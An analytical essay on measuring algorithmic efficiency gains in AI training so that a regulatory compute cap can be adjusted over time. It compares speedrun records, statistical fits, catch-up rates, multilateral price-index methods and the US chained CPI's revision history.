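A regulator who multiplies published gains from individual improvements, instead of comparing whole recipes, could overstate the total gain. The main experimental evidence for this comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who combined the improvements over the LSTM and found a gain of 7.9×, rather than the 21.7× expected from multiplying the individual gains.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. For each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The newer activation function, which transforms signals inside the network, gave a gain of 1.17×. A newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44×, and moving the step that rescales the network's internal signals gave 1.87×. Multiplied together with those from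 some smaller changes, the gains since 2017 came to 3.55×. But when they reverted all the changes at once, the modern recipe was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one.

The two discrepancies are one finding, because the switch from the LSTM accounts for about a sixfold gain in both the 21.7× and the 7.9×, and almost all of the difference comes from the later changes. The size of that difference is uncertain. The estimated gain from the later changes is 1.33× using curves fitted to many training runs and 2.7× using a comparison of single runs. Multiplying the individual gains therefore overstates the effect of the later changes by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the first estimate and 1.3 relative to the second. The second comparison may be fairer, since the individual gains also appear to come from single runs.

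Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. In an invented example, a recipe needs 100 units of compute, adding either of two changes alone makes no difference, and adding both reduces the requirement to 50. Removing either change from the finished recipe doubles the requirement, so each appears to be worth 2× and their product is 4×, although the true gain is 2×. If researchers instead add the changes one after the other, they measure 1× and then 2×, which multiply to the correct 2×.

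The four changes date from 2017 to 2023. If a regulator multiplied separate claims and overstated progress at the same rate for ten years, the index would be about five times too high on the first reading and 1.6 times too high on the second.

Claims from companies may contain another kind of double counting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", most of them around 1.2× and a few around 10×, and guessed that progress was about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that some of these multipliers may only repair earlier losses. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses may fall from 60% to 40%. If engineers restore the 60%, they might report a 1.5× gain, although the company is no more efficient than before. The index should exclude both the loss and the repair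 because they don't change the number of operations in a training run. If it counted one such 1.5× gain every year, it would be inflated about 58-fold after ten years.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a long public record of improvements, each tested on top of the earlier ones. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 speed records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

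Each record is a complete version of the training code that beats the previous best, so the gains from the 77 steps multiply to the total. METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7×, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0× and ideas invented for the speedrun gave 1.6×. Their product is 32×, which matches the total apart from rounding. Gains from separately tested changes would not necessarily multiply to the total.

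A lucky time does little harm to the total either, as long as it is the starting point for the next record, but it can make an individual step look like progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (July 2026) reports that METR gave six AI models the code from record 78 and asked them to improve it. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise when checked, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. When the remaining gains are this small, a regulator who treats each new record as a separate measurement could easily mistake noise for progress.

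The pace was very uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time fell to three minutes by January 2025, stayed near that level until July, and then fell to two minutes and twenty seconds over the next three months. Speed therefore rose 15× in the first eight months and 2.1× in the next fourteen. By July 2026, The Decoder reported a total speedup of 33× over 82 steps, only slightly more than in March.

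Much of the early gain was catch-up, since METR found that most of the first twenty records used or adapted methods that researchers already knew. If a regulator measured the base-year requirement with a similarly outdated recipe, the index would count catch-up as new progress. Because that error would be in v_0, later links would never cancel it. The base-year recipe should therefore get as much tuning as any later one.

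The speedrun measures time, but a compute cap limits operations. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that nearly all of the gain came from using fewer operations. Faster software and other changes that do not affect the operation count contributed only about 1.1×. Because the starting code imitates GPT-2, Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 and gets about 1.6× a year. METR notes that a separate analysis by the economist Parker Whitfill gives a similar rate for FLOP. However, Whitfill puts the total speedup since 2019 at 707×, while Gundlach puts the fall in cost at about 75×.

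The speedrun keeps the data fixed, but Gundlach estimates that better data and better use of it have added roughly another factor of ten since 2019, which would raise the rate to about 2.2× a year. Over ten years, 1.6× a year compounds to about 110× and 2.2× to about 2,700×. The higher rate is much less certain because the estimate of the data gain relies on little information about GPT-2 and on a single benchmark.

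Even the lower rate may not apply to large models. Experiments by Gundlach and his colleagues imply a 2.85× gain from 2019 to 2023, whereas the speedrun's average rate would give 6.77×. He suggests that some speedrun tricks may not work in larger models, that contributors may have tuned their code too closely to one benchmark, and that the experiments may have missed some real improvements.

### The disputed yearly rates

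Outside the speedrun, published rates differ by far more than any plausible error in one link. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. Compounded over ten years, the two ends differ by a factor of about ten trillion.

The 3× comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted a formula to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The formula relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters N, its amount of training data D and its publication year Y:

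L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y_0)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y_0))

Here A, B, α, β, a and b are constants, and Y_0 is a reference year. The ratio b/β is the yearly rate, in logarithms, at which a given amount of data becomes more useful, and a/α is the same rate for parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the sum of the two ratios is the rate for compute. Ho and colleagues found that compute requirements halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Of the roughly 90 versions of the formula they tried, the one they chose explained about 91% of the variation in held-out losses.

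A formula can predict losses well and still attribute to time an improvement that came from something else. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, so β is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If they use less data than other developers, β is too low and the rate is too high.

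Whitfill cannot tell whether dataset size is positively or negatively correlated with the quality of algorithms, so he simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the original study. He set the true rate of progress in using data at 0.45 a year, in natural logarithms. The estimated rate was 0.165 when the correlation was 0.5 and 0.93 when it was −0.5. Over ten years, the true rate would produce a 90× gain, while the two estimates would imply gains of about 5× and 11,000×. Whitfill cautions that these figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

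Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas the fit gives about 0.04, which suggests that the fit overstates progress. Because β is in the denominator, a first-pass correction would divide the logarithm of the yearly gain by about nine. A rate of 2.83× a year would become 1.12×, and ten years of progress would total 3.2×. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

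The full correction is probably too severe. Whitfill says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. A rate of 1.12× a year is hard to reconcile with the 1.7× measured for AlexNet's accuracy or the 1.6× for GPT-2's loss. After updating the data, Ho gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× a year for his original estimate, which reflects the difficulty of estimating the rate better than the published interval did.

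Gundlach and colleagues avoid this selection problem because they chose the algorithm and the compute for every run themselves, but their estimate of 2.1× a year depends on extrapolating from small experiments. Changing the exponent gap by 25% gives an eleven-year total of 485× to 35,860×, which is equivalent to 1.8× to 2.6× a year. When they changed the exponents without holding the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but those extremes conflict with the losses they measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects models in which progress depends on time alone because Gundlach and colleagues found that gains depend on scale.

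### Catching up with earlier models

MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, published the highest rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Unlike the other rates, these measure how quickly later models matched a capability that an earlier model had already reached. For each capability level, the post fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any before them. The median of the resulting rates is 16× a year, and an average that weights the levels by the analyst's judgement is 60×. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

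In principle, a cap should follow the lowest compute needed to reach base-year capability, and an industry-wide average can be a misleading guide to that minimum. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that improvements shared by all developers raised compute efficiency by 7.5× over the period it studied. But methods specific to one developer could change the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61×, and the lowest compute that reached a modest level of capability fell by up to 8,000×. A regulator who adjusted the cap only for the shared gain could leave it about a thousand times too high for that modest level.

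Catch-up rates are very noisy. Epoch AI notes that one of MIRI's capability levels gives 30,000× a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found a very wide range when it compared models directly. Extrapolating from a short period magnifies errors. If the compute estimate for the last model on a two-year line is too low by a factor of two, the yearly rate is too high by a factor of 1.4, which compounds to a factor of 32 over ten years. The estimates may also include models that learned from larger ones, without counting the larger models' training compute.

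Ho's best guess, which includes gains from post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He considers the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day.

A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools several kinds of estimates. One uses the prices of openly available models that reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, this estimate is a gain of 3.22× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×. The paper treats the similarity between this rate and the 8.4-month halving time as agreement between measurements of efficiency in training and in use.

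That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs to small models learning from ever better large ones, a different process from making training more efficient. The pool also includes the nine-month doubling time for image classifiers, which comes from the study that Ho and colleagues based their method on. If the shared method has a flaw, averaging the two results will not remove it.

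### The same rates after ten years

The table extends each yearly rate, and its range where there is one, over ten years.

| Source | Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* | Speedrun records, data held fixed | 1.6× | 110× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated over 2012–2023 | 2.1× (1.8× to 2.6×) | 1,700× (280× to 14,000×) |
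| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical fit, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 20,000× (340× to 110 million×) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Prices of open models | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 120,000× (75× to 200 million×) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement | 10× (2× to 50×) | 10 billion× (1,000× to 10^17×) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 10^12× to 6 × 10^17× |

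Even yearly estimates that are close together diverge over a decade. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 2.1× a year with 2.83×, which is Ho and colleagues' result with the halving time rounded to eight months. The two rates differ by 35% after one year, but after ten they compound to about 1,670× and 33,000×, a twentyfold difference. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall to 6 × 10^20 at the lower rate and 3 × 10^19 at the higher one. The rounding also matters, since a halving time of 8.4 months gives 20,000× instead of 33,000×.

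A regulator who measured every link would not have to pick one of these rates in advance, but would have to choose a method. If the difference between two methods persisted from year to year, it would act like a constant bias.

The catch-up rates are too high to use for a ten-year schedule. At 16× a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall in ten years to about 9 × 10^11 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about a thousandth of a second. No one could train a useful language model with so little computation, so the rate would have to slow long before the tenth year.

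## Comparing every year with every other year

A multilateral index is an alternative to direct comparison and chaining. It compares every year with every other year and combines the results into one series. Economists have mainly used such indices to compare prices between countries. Fox and colleagues credit a 1981 paper by Balk with the idea of applying them to a series of months or years.

### The GEKS formula

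The multilateral index that Fox and colleagues favour belongs to a group called GEKS, after Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc (the same Szulc who analysed bouncing prices). For efficiency gains over years 0 to T, the formula is

E_GEKS(s, t) = ∏ [E(s, k) × E(k, t)]^(1/(T + 1))

where ∏ is the product over every year k from 0 to T, and E is the direct gain between two years under a formula such as Fisher's. Each bracket contains one route from year s to year t, with a stop in year k, and the index is the geometric mean of all the routes. A stop in year s or year t adds nothing, so the direct comparison counts twice.

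To see why the result is transitive, let A_t be the geometric mean of the direct gains from every year to year t:

A_t = ∏ E(k, t)^(1/(T + 1))

Fisher's index passes the time-reversal test, so E(s, k) = 1/E(k, s), and the GEKS formula simplifies to A_t/A_s. Each year now has a single number, and the links between years have to multiply correctly:

(A_1/A_0) × (A_2/A_1) = A_2/A_0

In the two-target example with year-2 runs of (2, 3), the direct gain over two years is 10× and the chained Fisher gain is 10.42×. GEKS counts the direct route twice and the route through year 1 once, which gives (10 × 10 × 10.42)^(1/3), or 10.14×.

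Both targets gained exactly 10×, so 10.14× is still slightly too high. Fox and colleagues describe multilateral indices as free from chain drift by construction, but this means only that the index is internally consistent. With three years of data, GEKS keeps a third of the drift, measured in logarithms.

GEKS could do more to reduce measurement error. If a regulator separately measured all 55 pairs of years from 0 to 10, with independent errors that each had a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in the ten-year GEKS gain would have a standard deviation of 0.085. The estimate would have a 95% chance of being within a factor of 1.2 of the true gain, compared with a factor of 1.5 for one direct comparison and 3.5 for ten chained links.

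Every pair of years needs some targets in common, and a target that goes out of date within two years cannot connect year 0 to year 10. Melser, whom Fox and colleagues cite, proposed giving less weight to pairs with little overlap, which helps when the overlap is small but not when a pair has no targets in common.

The choice of formula inside GEKS also matters when records contain mistakes. In the British supermarket data, the recorded quantities of three flavoured milk products changed suddenly, possibly because someone had changed the unit of measurement. The GEKS index for that category fell by 43% in one month with Fisher's formula and by 2.5% with Törnqvist's. Törnqvist's was less affected because it uses spending shares, which had barely changed. A regulator that might miscount the training runs aimed at each target would have a similar reason to prefer it.

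### Why each new year changes the past

Every GEKS figure depends on all the years in the calculation, so adding a year changes the earlier figures. Suppose that in year 3 of the two-target example, the requirements fall to 2 and 5 units and the runs return to (3, 1). The table shows the gain since year 0 as the regulator would calculate it each year. Each row is a vintage, one published version of figures that are later revised.

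| Calculated in | Gain to year 1 | Gain to year 2 | Gain to year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.22× | | |
| Year 2 | 3.18× | 10.14× | |
| Year 3 | 3.19× | 10.21× | 31.9× |

The changes are small, but a legal limit needs a definite value. If the cap started at 10^24 FLOP, the year-1 cap would be 3.10 × 10^23 FLOP when the regulator announced it and 3.15 × 10^23 a year later. A run of 3.12 × 10^23 FLOP would be illegal when it took place, even though the revised cap would have allowed it. The year-2 revision lowers the cap, so a developer who had trained right up to the announced limit would be over the revised one.

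The law could count only the first vintage, but then each year's cap would come from a different calculation, and the published series would no longer be transitive. Statistical offices face the same problem, since they normally revise a headline consumer price index only if they find a significant error.

### Rolling windows and splices

Their solution is a rolling window. The office calculates a multilateral index over a fixed number of periods, moves the window forward by one period when new data arrive, and attaches only the newest figure to the published series, using a method called a splice.

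Suppose the window covers three years. In year 3, the regulator drops year 0 and calculates GEKS over years 1 to 3. The new window gives a gain of 3.09× from year 2 to year 3, and 10× from year 1 to year 3. A movement splice attaches the new figure at the most recent shared year, year 2, which gives 10.14 × 3.09, or 31.4×. A window splice attaches it at the oldest shared year, year 1, which gives 3.18 × 10, or 31.8×. A mean splice takes the geometric mean of the results from all the shared years, here 31.6×. All three leave the earlier figures unchanged but differ from the 31.9× that GEKS gives over the full four years. The difference is drift, which returns because year 3 is never compared with year 0.

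Fox and colleagues measured this drift by comparing spliced indices with a multilateral index over all 96 months, much as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has tested its own chained index against a multilateral one. With 25-month windows and the Törnqvist version of GEKS, the mean splice was off by 0.01 percentage points a month in the median category, or 1.3 points over the eight years. The chained index was off by 0.13 points a month. They recommend the mean splice because it does not rely on a single month that might be unusual.

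The drift was worse in categories where products were replaced quickly. Each additional percentage point of yearly spending that went to new products was associated with about 0.17 points more drift by the end of the period. This relationship is weak, since all the tested factors together explained only 13% of the variation between categories. Still, it is worrying for an efficiency index, whose targets may be almost completely replaced within two or three years.

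### Putting AI models on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, is the closest thing to a multilateral index in AI measurement. Its method can compare two models that were never evaluated on the same benchmark, provided that other models connect them.

The statistical model gives each AI model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark j a difficulty D_j and a slope α_j. The predicted score is

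score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_j (C_m − D_j)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1 and the older one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on the older benchmark, so its capability is 0. A second model scores 73% on the older benchmark and 27% on the newer one. Its first score implies a capability of 1, and its second score then implies that the newer benchmark has a difficulty of 2. If a third model scores 73% on the newer benchmark, its capability is 3. The first and third models are therefore three units apart, although they have no benchmark in common.

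The researchers estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They excluded models with three or fewer scores. Shifting or stretching the scale would fit the data equally well, so they fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The researchers repeated the estimate a hundred times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time, and the median rate was 0.54.

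### From capability to compute

The capability scale uses no information about training compute. To estimate efficiency gains, the researchers added a second equation:

C = k · ln F + Q

Here F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the capability gained when the logarithm of compute rises by one, and Q (b in the paper) is the quality of the algorithm. If Q rises by ΔQ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(ΔQ/k).

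k is hard to estimate because newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms. The researchers therefore estimated it within families of models that Meta trained with the same recipe at different sizes, where any difference in capability should come from compute. Three families had enough data: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average k was 0.168. With that value, Q rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the central estimate is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. Over ten years, that compounds to 60 million×, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP.

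The paper gives a range of 1× to 50× a year. This is not a single confidence interval, since it runs from the lowest limit for any family to the highest:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain per year among the most capable models (95% interval) | Gain per year among the most efficient models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
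| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |

Each family has only four models, and small differences in k have large effects. At k = 0.20, a developer using a fixed recipe would need about 190 times as much compute to get from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's. At k = 0.12, the developer would need about 6,300 times as much. When extra compute adds less capability, the equation attributes more of the observed progress to algorithms. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

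The last column is closer to the measure needed for a cap, because it tracks the models with the highest Q at any time, whatever their capability. Its central estimate is 9× a year.

Other ways of estimating k from the same scores widen the disagreement. Fitting one line through all the models, regardless of recipe, gives 2.7× a year among the most capable models. The researchers expect this figure to be too low because better algorithms make compute look more productive than it is. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and release date together gives 20× a year. Compounded over ten years, the gains from these two rates differ by a factor of about 500 million. The capability scale is fairly stable, so most of the uncertainty comes from converting it into compute.

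The second equation also assumes that k never changes. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a better algorithm would then raise the line without changing its slope, so the gain would be the same at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, however, the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers varied with compute. The Rosetta Stone researchers acknowledge the problem but did not have enough data to test for it. A regulator therefore cannot determine from their estimate whether the gain at the cap's scale is larger or smaller than 6×.

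### How far the likeness goes

AI capability scores resemble a multilateral price index in structure. Each model has one score, just as each year has one A_t in GEKS, so comparisons between models are transitive. All the data enter one calculation, so new data can change old results.

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and warns that a model's score can shift even when its test results have not changed. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Gemini 3 Flash is 0.9 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, but 3.0 points behind in a later Epoch AI table. Both changes are within the published margins of error, and Epoch AI now uses a different statistical method, which may account for some of the shift. But the relative change of 3.9 points corresponds to a factor of roughly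 2.6 in training compute if k is 0.168. If a regulator used such scores to decide which older model a new one had matched, the cap could move by that much without anyone training a new model.

The Geary-Khamis index, rather than GEKS, is probably the price index most similar to the Rosetta Stone model. Like that model, it solves for all its unknowns together, finding one price level for each period and one quality factor for each product. It treats products as perfect substitutes once the quality factors are applied, much as the Rosetta Stone model treats benchmarks as harder or easier tests of the same ability. In the supermarket data, Geary-Khamis differed more from the other multilateral indices than they did from each other, and it was more sensitive to the choice of splice.

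The assumption of a single ability is only roughly true for AI. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The problem is worse when the scale also includes people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and little better than chance on very hard science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. No single ranking can reproduce both patterns, so the post uses four scales.

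The Rosetta Stone model differs from a price index most clearly in its weights. A price index weights goods by what people buy, and a compute index could weight targets by the compute spent on each. In the Rosetta Stone model, a benchmark's influence depends partly on how many models were tested on it. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, its weight would roughly double. The outputs also differ. GEKS gives an efficiency multiplier, and a regulator can divide a cap by it directly. The Rosetta Stone model gives capability scores in arbitrary units, so the regulator has to estimate k before using them.

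### Retraining the base-year recipe

Another remedy is to publish yearly links and occasionally check them against a direct comparison. For example, every five years the regulator could train the base-year recipe with the original cap's compute, then find the smallest run in which the current recipe matches it. Over a decade, this would take twelve comparisons (ten links and two checks), compared with 55 for a full GEKS index.

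The test has to be run at the original cap's scale because the gain could be different at a smaller scale. At full speed, a thousand H100 chips would need about twelve days to perform 10^24 operations. By year 5, the run would far exceed the cap then in force, so the law would need to exempt it. The resulting model should be no more capable than one that was lawful in the base year, as long as nobody applies newer post-training to it.

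If the regulator had kept the original model, it could retest that model instead of retraining it. But retraining also checks the recorded compute, and repeating the run shows how much of the result is due to luck. In either case, the base-year developers would have to preserve their code, data and settings.

If the regulator measures each link at the previous year's cap, as described earlier, the links and the direct check measure the same thing. If the links used newer targets instead, some of the discrepancy between the two would reflect a difference in what they measure rather than an error.

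### Spreading the discrepancy

Suppose the first five links multiply to 240×, but a direct check in year 5 gives 150×. The links have then overstated the gain by a factor of 1.6, and the cap is 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP instead of 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

Statistical offices have a similar problem when quarterly estimates of national output, which rely on partial data, disagree with a fuller annual estimate. They generally trust the annual figure for the level and the quarterly figures for the movements in between, so they adjust the quarterly series to match the annual figure while changing its movements as little as possible. The Denton method is a standard way to do this.

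For an efficiency index, the equivalent is to choose corrections to the logarithms of the links that add up to the required total and have the smallest sum of squares. The solution is to make them all equal. Here each link is divided by 1.6^(1/5), or 1.099:

| Year | Published link | Published index | Corrected link | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0× | 3.0× | 2.73× | 2.73× |
| 2 | 2.5× | 7.5× | 2.28× | 6.21× |
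| 3 | 4.0× | 30× | 3.64× | 22.6× |
| 4 | 2.5× | 75× | 2.28× | 51.5× |
| 5 | 3.2× | 240× | 2.91× | 150× |

Equal corrections are appropriate only if the links are equally reliable. If the regulator changed benchmarks in year 3, and the error in that year's link had twice the standard deviation of the errors in the others, that link should receive four times as much of the correction as each other link. It would then fall from 4.0× to 3.16×, while the other four would each fall by about 6%.

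The direct check also has error. If its standard deviation is the same as that of one link, 0.2 in logarithms, the five links together have five times its variance. The best estimate then applies five-sixths of the correction, which gives a gain of 162× instead of 150×.

With errors of that size, chance would produce a discrepancy of about 1.6. A constant bias of 10% a year would produce almost the same result, and one check is not enough to distinguish bias from chance.

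The check is still useful because it stops errors from accumulating. If the regulator multiplies the year-5 check by five new links, the year-10 index has a 95% chance of being within a factor of 2.6 of the true value, rather than 3.5 for ten links alone. A second check in year 10 narrows this to 1.5.

The corrected history helps researchers estimate how fast efficiency has grown, but it can't change the limits that applied in earlier years. A regulator could introduce the new cap at once or phase it in over several years. Phasing it in prohibits some harmless runs for longer if the old cap was too low. If the old cap was too high, any delay lets developers train more models that the legislators meant to prevent, and lowering the cap later does not remove those models.

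## The chained consumer price index in practice

The United States already uses the Chained Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (C-CPI-U) to adjust legal limits, including the incomes at which higher federal tax rates begin, even though the index's latest values are always provisional. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published the index since August 2002, which is long enough to measure how large its revisions are and how far it drifts.

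### Why there are two indices

The headline index, the CPI-U, tracks the price of a basket whose quantities stay fixed until the Bureau updates them. The Bureau updated them about once a decade until 2002, then every two years, and has done so every year since 2023. If steak becomes more expensive between updates, some households buy chicken instead, and the index overstates how much more they must spend to live as well as before. Economists call this substitution bias.

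In December 1996, an advisory commission under the economist Michael Boskin gave the Senate Finance Committee its estimate of the bias. It attributed 0.15 percentage points of measured inflation a year to switching between item categories, such as from steak to chicken, and another 0.25 to switching within a category, such as from whole milk to low-fat milk.

The Bureau treated the two problems separately. In 1999 it began using geometric means within most item categories. A geometric mean with fixed weights needs no new spending data, because it assumes households keep spending the same share on each product and so buy less of whatever becomes more expensive. To account for households switching between categories, the Bureau needed a new index, the C-CPI-U.

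Cage, Greenlees and Jackman (2003), in *Introducing the Chained Consumer Price Index*, trace the idea to a committee that recommended an index of constant living standards in 1961. They also list earlier estimates of the bias between categories, which range from 0.1 points a year for 1958–73 to 0.27 for 1982–91. The last figure came from a chained index. A fixed-base index gave 0.20 for the same years, so chaining raised the estimated bias by about a third.

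A few tenths of a point a year add up when a law applies them to a whole country's taxes and pensions. The Congressional Research Service reports in *The Chained Consumer Price Index* (2013) that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 2004 that the federal debt would have been about $200 billion lower if tax and benefit rules had followed the chained index over the previous decade.

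### From 80,000 prices to one number

The Bureau builds both indices in two stages. In 2003, when Cage and colleagues described the method, it collected about 80,000 prices a month and combined them into 8,018 elementary indices, one for each pairing of 211 item categories with 38 areas. The index for watches in Chicago, for example, averaged the price changes of about ten watches. (Since 2018 there have been 243 categories and 32 areas, which makes 7,776 pairings.)

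Both indices use these elementary indices but combine them differently. The Bureau calculates each monthly link of the final C-CPI-U with the Törnqvist formula, the weighted geometric mean described earlier. The weight of Chicago watches, for example, is the average of their shares of spending in the current month and the month before.

Monthly links were risky because the spending shares come from a household survey with small samples for any one category in any one city, and many of the shares are seasonal. Cage and colleagues say the Bureau considered an annual index but thought it would be much less useful. They concede that index theory gave little guidance on many of the details, though simulations with past data suggested that these details would hardly affect the overall index.

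The survey data also arrive late. In the original system, spending data for 2001 were ready only in the last quarter of 2002. The Bureau expected users to construct their own versions if it waited for the data, so it published an initial value with each month's CPI-U, an interim value the following February and a final value the February after that. The wait for a final value ranged from 14 months for December to 25 months for January.

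In 2015 the Bureau began revising the index every quarter. Each monthly value now has an initial vintage, three interim vintages and a final vintage, which appears about a year after the first. According to *Improving initial estimates of the Chained Consumer Price Index* (Klick, 2018), this shortened the wait by 11 months on average.

### Guessing how buyers respond

Until the spending data arrive, the Bureau has to assume how households respond to new prices. Since 2015 it has used a constant-elasticity formula, which in its simplest form is

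P = [Σ s_0 · r^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

where r is an item's price ratio, s_0 is its earlier share of spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If one item's price rises by 1% relative to another's, households buy about σ% less of it relative to the other. With σ = 0 they do not respond at all, and the formula is Laspeyres. As σ approaches 1, it becomes a geometric mean with fixed weights, which is roughly what the Bureau used for preliminary values before 2015.

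The Bureau sets σ at 0.6. The estimate comes from a regression of changes in log spending shares on changes in log prices. Under the formula, an item's share rises by (1 − σ)% when its price rises 1% faster than average. The slope was about 0.4, so σ is about 0.6.

Estimates of σ from single months were useless for this purpose because they ranged from 0.06 to 2.78. When Klick pooled the data over longer periods, the estimates ranged only from 0.56 to 0.60. The Bureau changes σ only if the pooled estimate moves by more than 0.1. The method still assumes that people switch between petrol and public transport as readily as between coffee and tea.

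A regulator could produce a preliminary efficiency index the same way. In the two-target example, the requirements fall from 100 units each to 20 and 50. With equal starting shares and σ = 0.6, the preliminary gain is 3.03×. If the regulator later learns that developers aimed three runs at the first target and one at the second, the final Törnqvist gain is 3.23×, and the preliminary cap was about 6% too high. If they instead aimed one run at the first and three at the second, the final gain is 2.65×, and the preliminary cap was about 12% too low.

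In those two cases, σ is about 1.2 and −1.2. Nobody has estimated σ for AI developers, and even its sign is uncertain, since developers may abandon a target once it takes little compute to reach. The Bureau, by contrast, could learn from years of household records that people usually buy more of the goods that have become cheaper relative to others.

### How large the revisions are

Klick tested the formula on the years 2002 to 2012. The preliminary estimate of twelve-month inflation differed from the final one by 0.129 percentage points on average, compared with 0.200 for the older formula. These figures isolate the effect of the formula, so they exclude revisions caused by changes to the earlier value to which a preliminary value is attached.

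The published record includes both kinds, and some of its revisions were much larger. The Congressional Research Service compiled the following rates for the twelve months to December, all from before the 2015 changes:

| Year | C-CPI-U, initial | C-CPI-U, interim | C-CPI-U, final | CPI-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2008 | −0.4% | −0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2009 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
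| 2011 | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The 2009 figures show that a later vintage can be less accurate than an earlier one. The initial value was close to the final one, but the interim value was 1.3 points too high. The interim value for 2008 had been too low, which offset part of this error. Over the two years, the interim rates compound to 3.2% and the final ones to 2.7%.

During the pandemic, in April 2020, urban households spent 16.8% less in total than a year earlier, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics note from December 2021. Air fares fell from 0.90% of spending in January to 0.02% in April, and hotels from 0.79% to 0.08%, while food at home rose from 7.7% to 9.2%. The CPI-U still used spending patterns from 2017 and 2018, which gave air fares a weight of almost 0.8%.

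The Bureau calls the revisions from April to June small, and they were small relative to the level of the index. From 2015 to 2019, the final index was on average 0.18 points lower than the initial one. It was 0.39 points lower in January 2020 but 0.47 points higher by December, on an index of about 146. The revisions had a substantial effect on measured inflation from January to December 2020, which was 0.5% using the initial values and 1.1% using the final ones.

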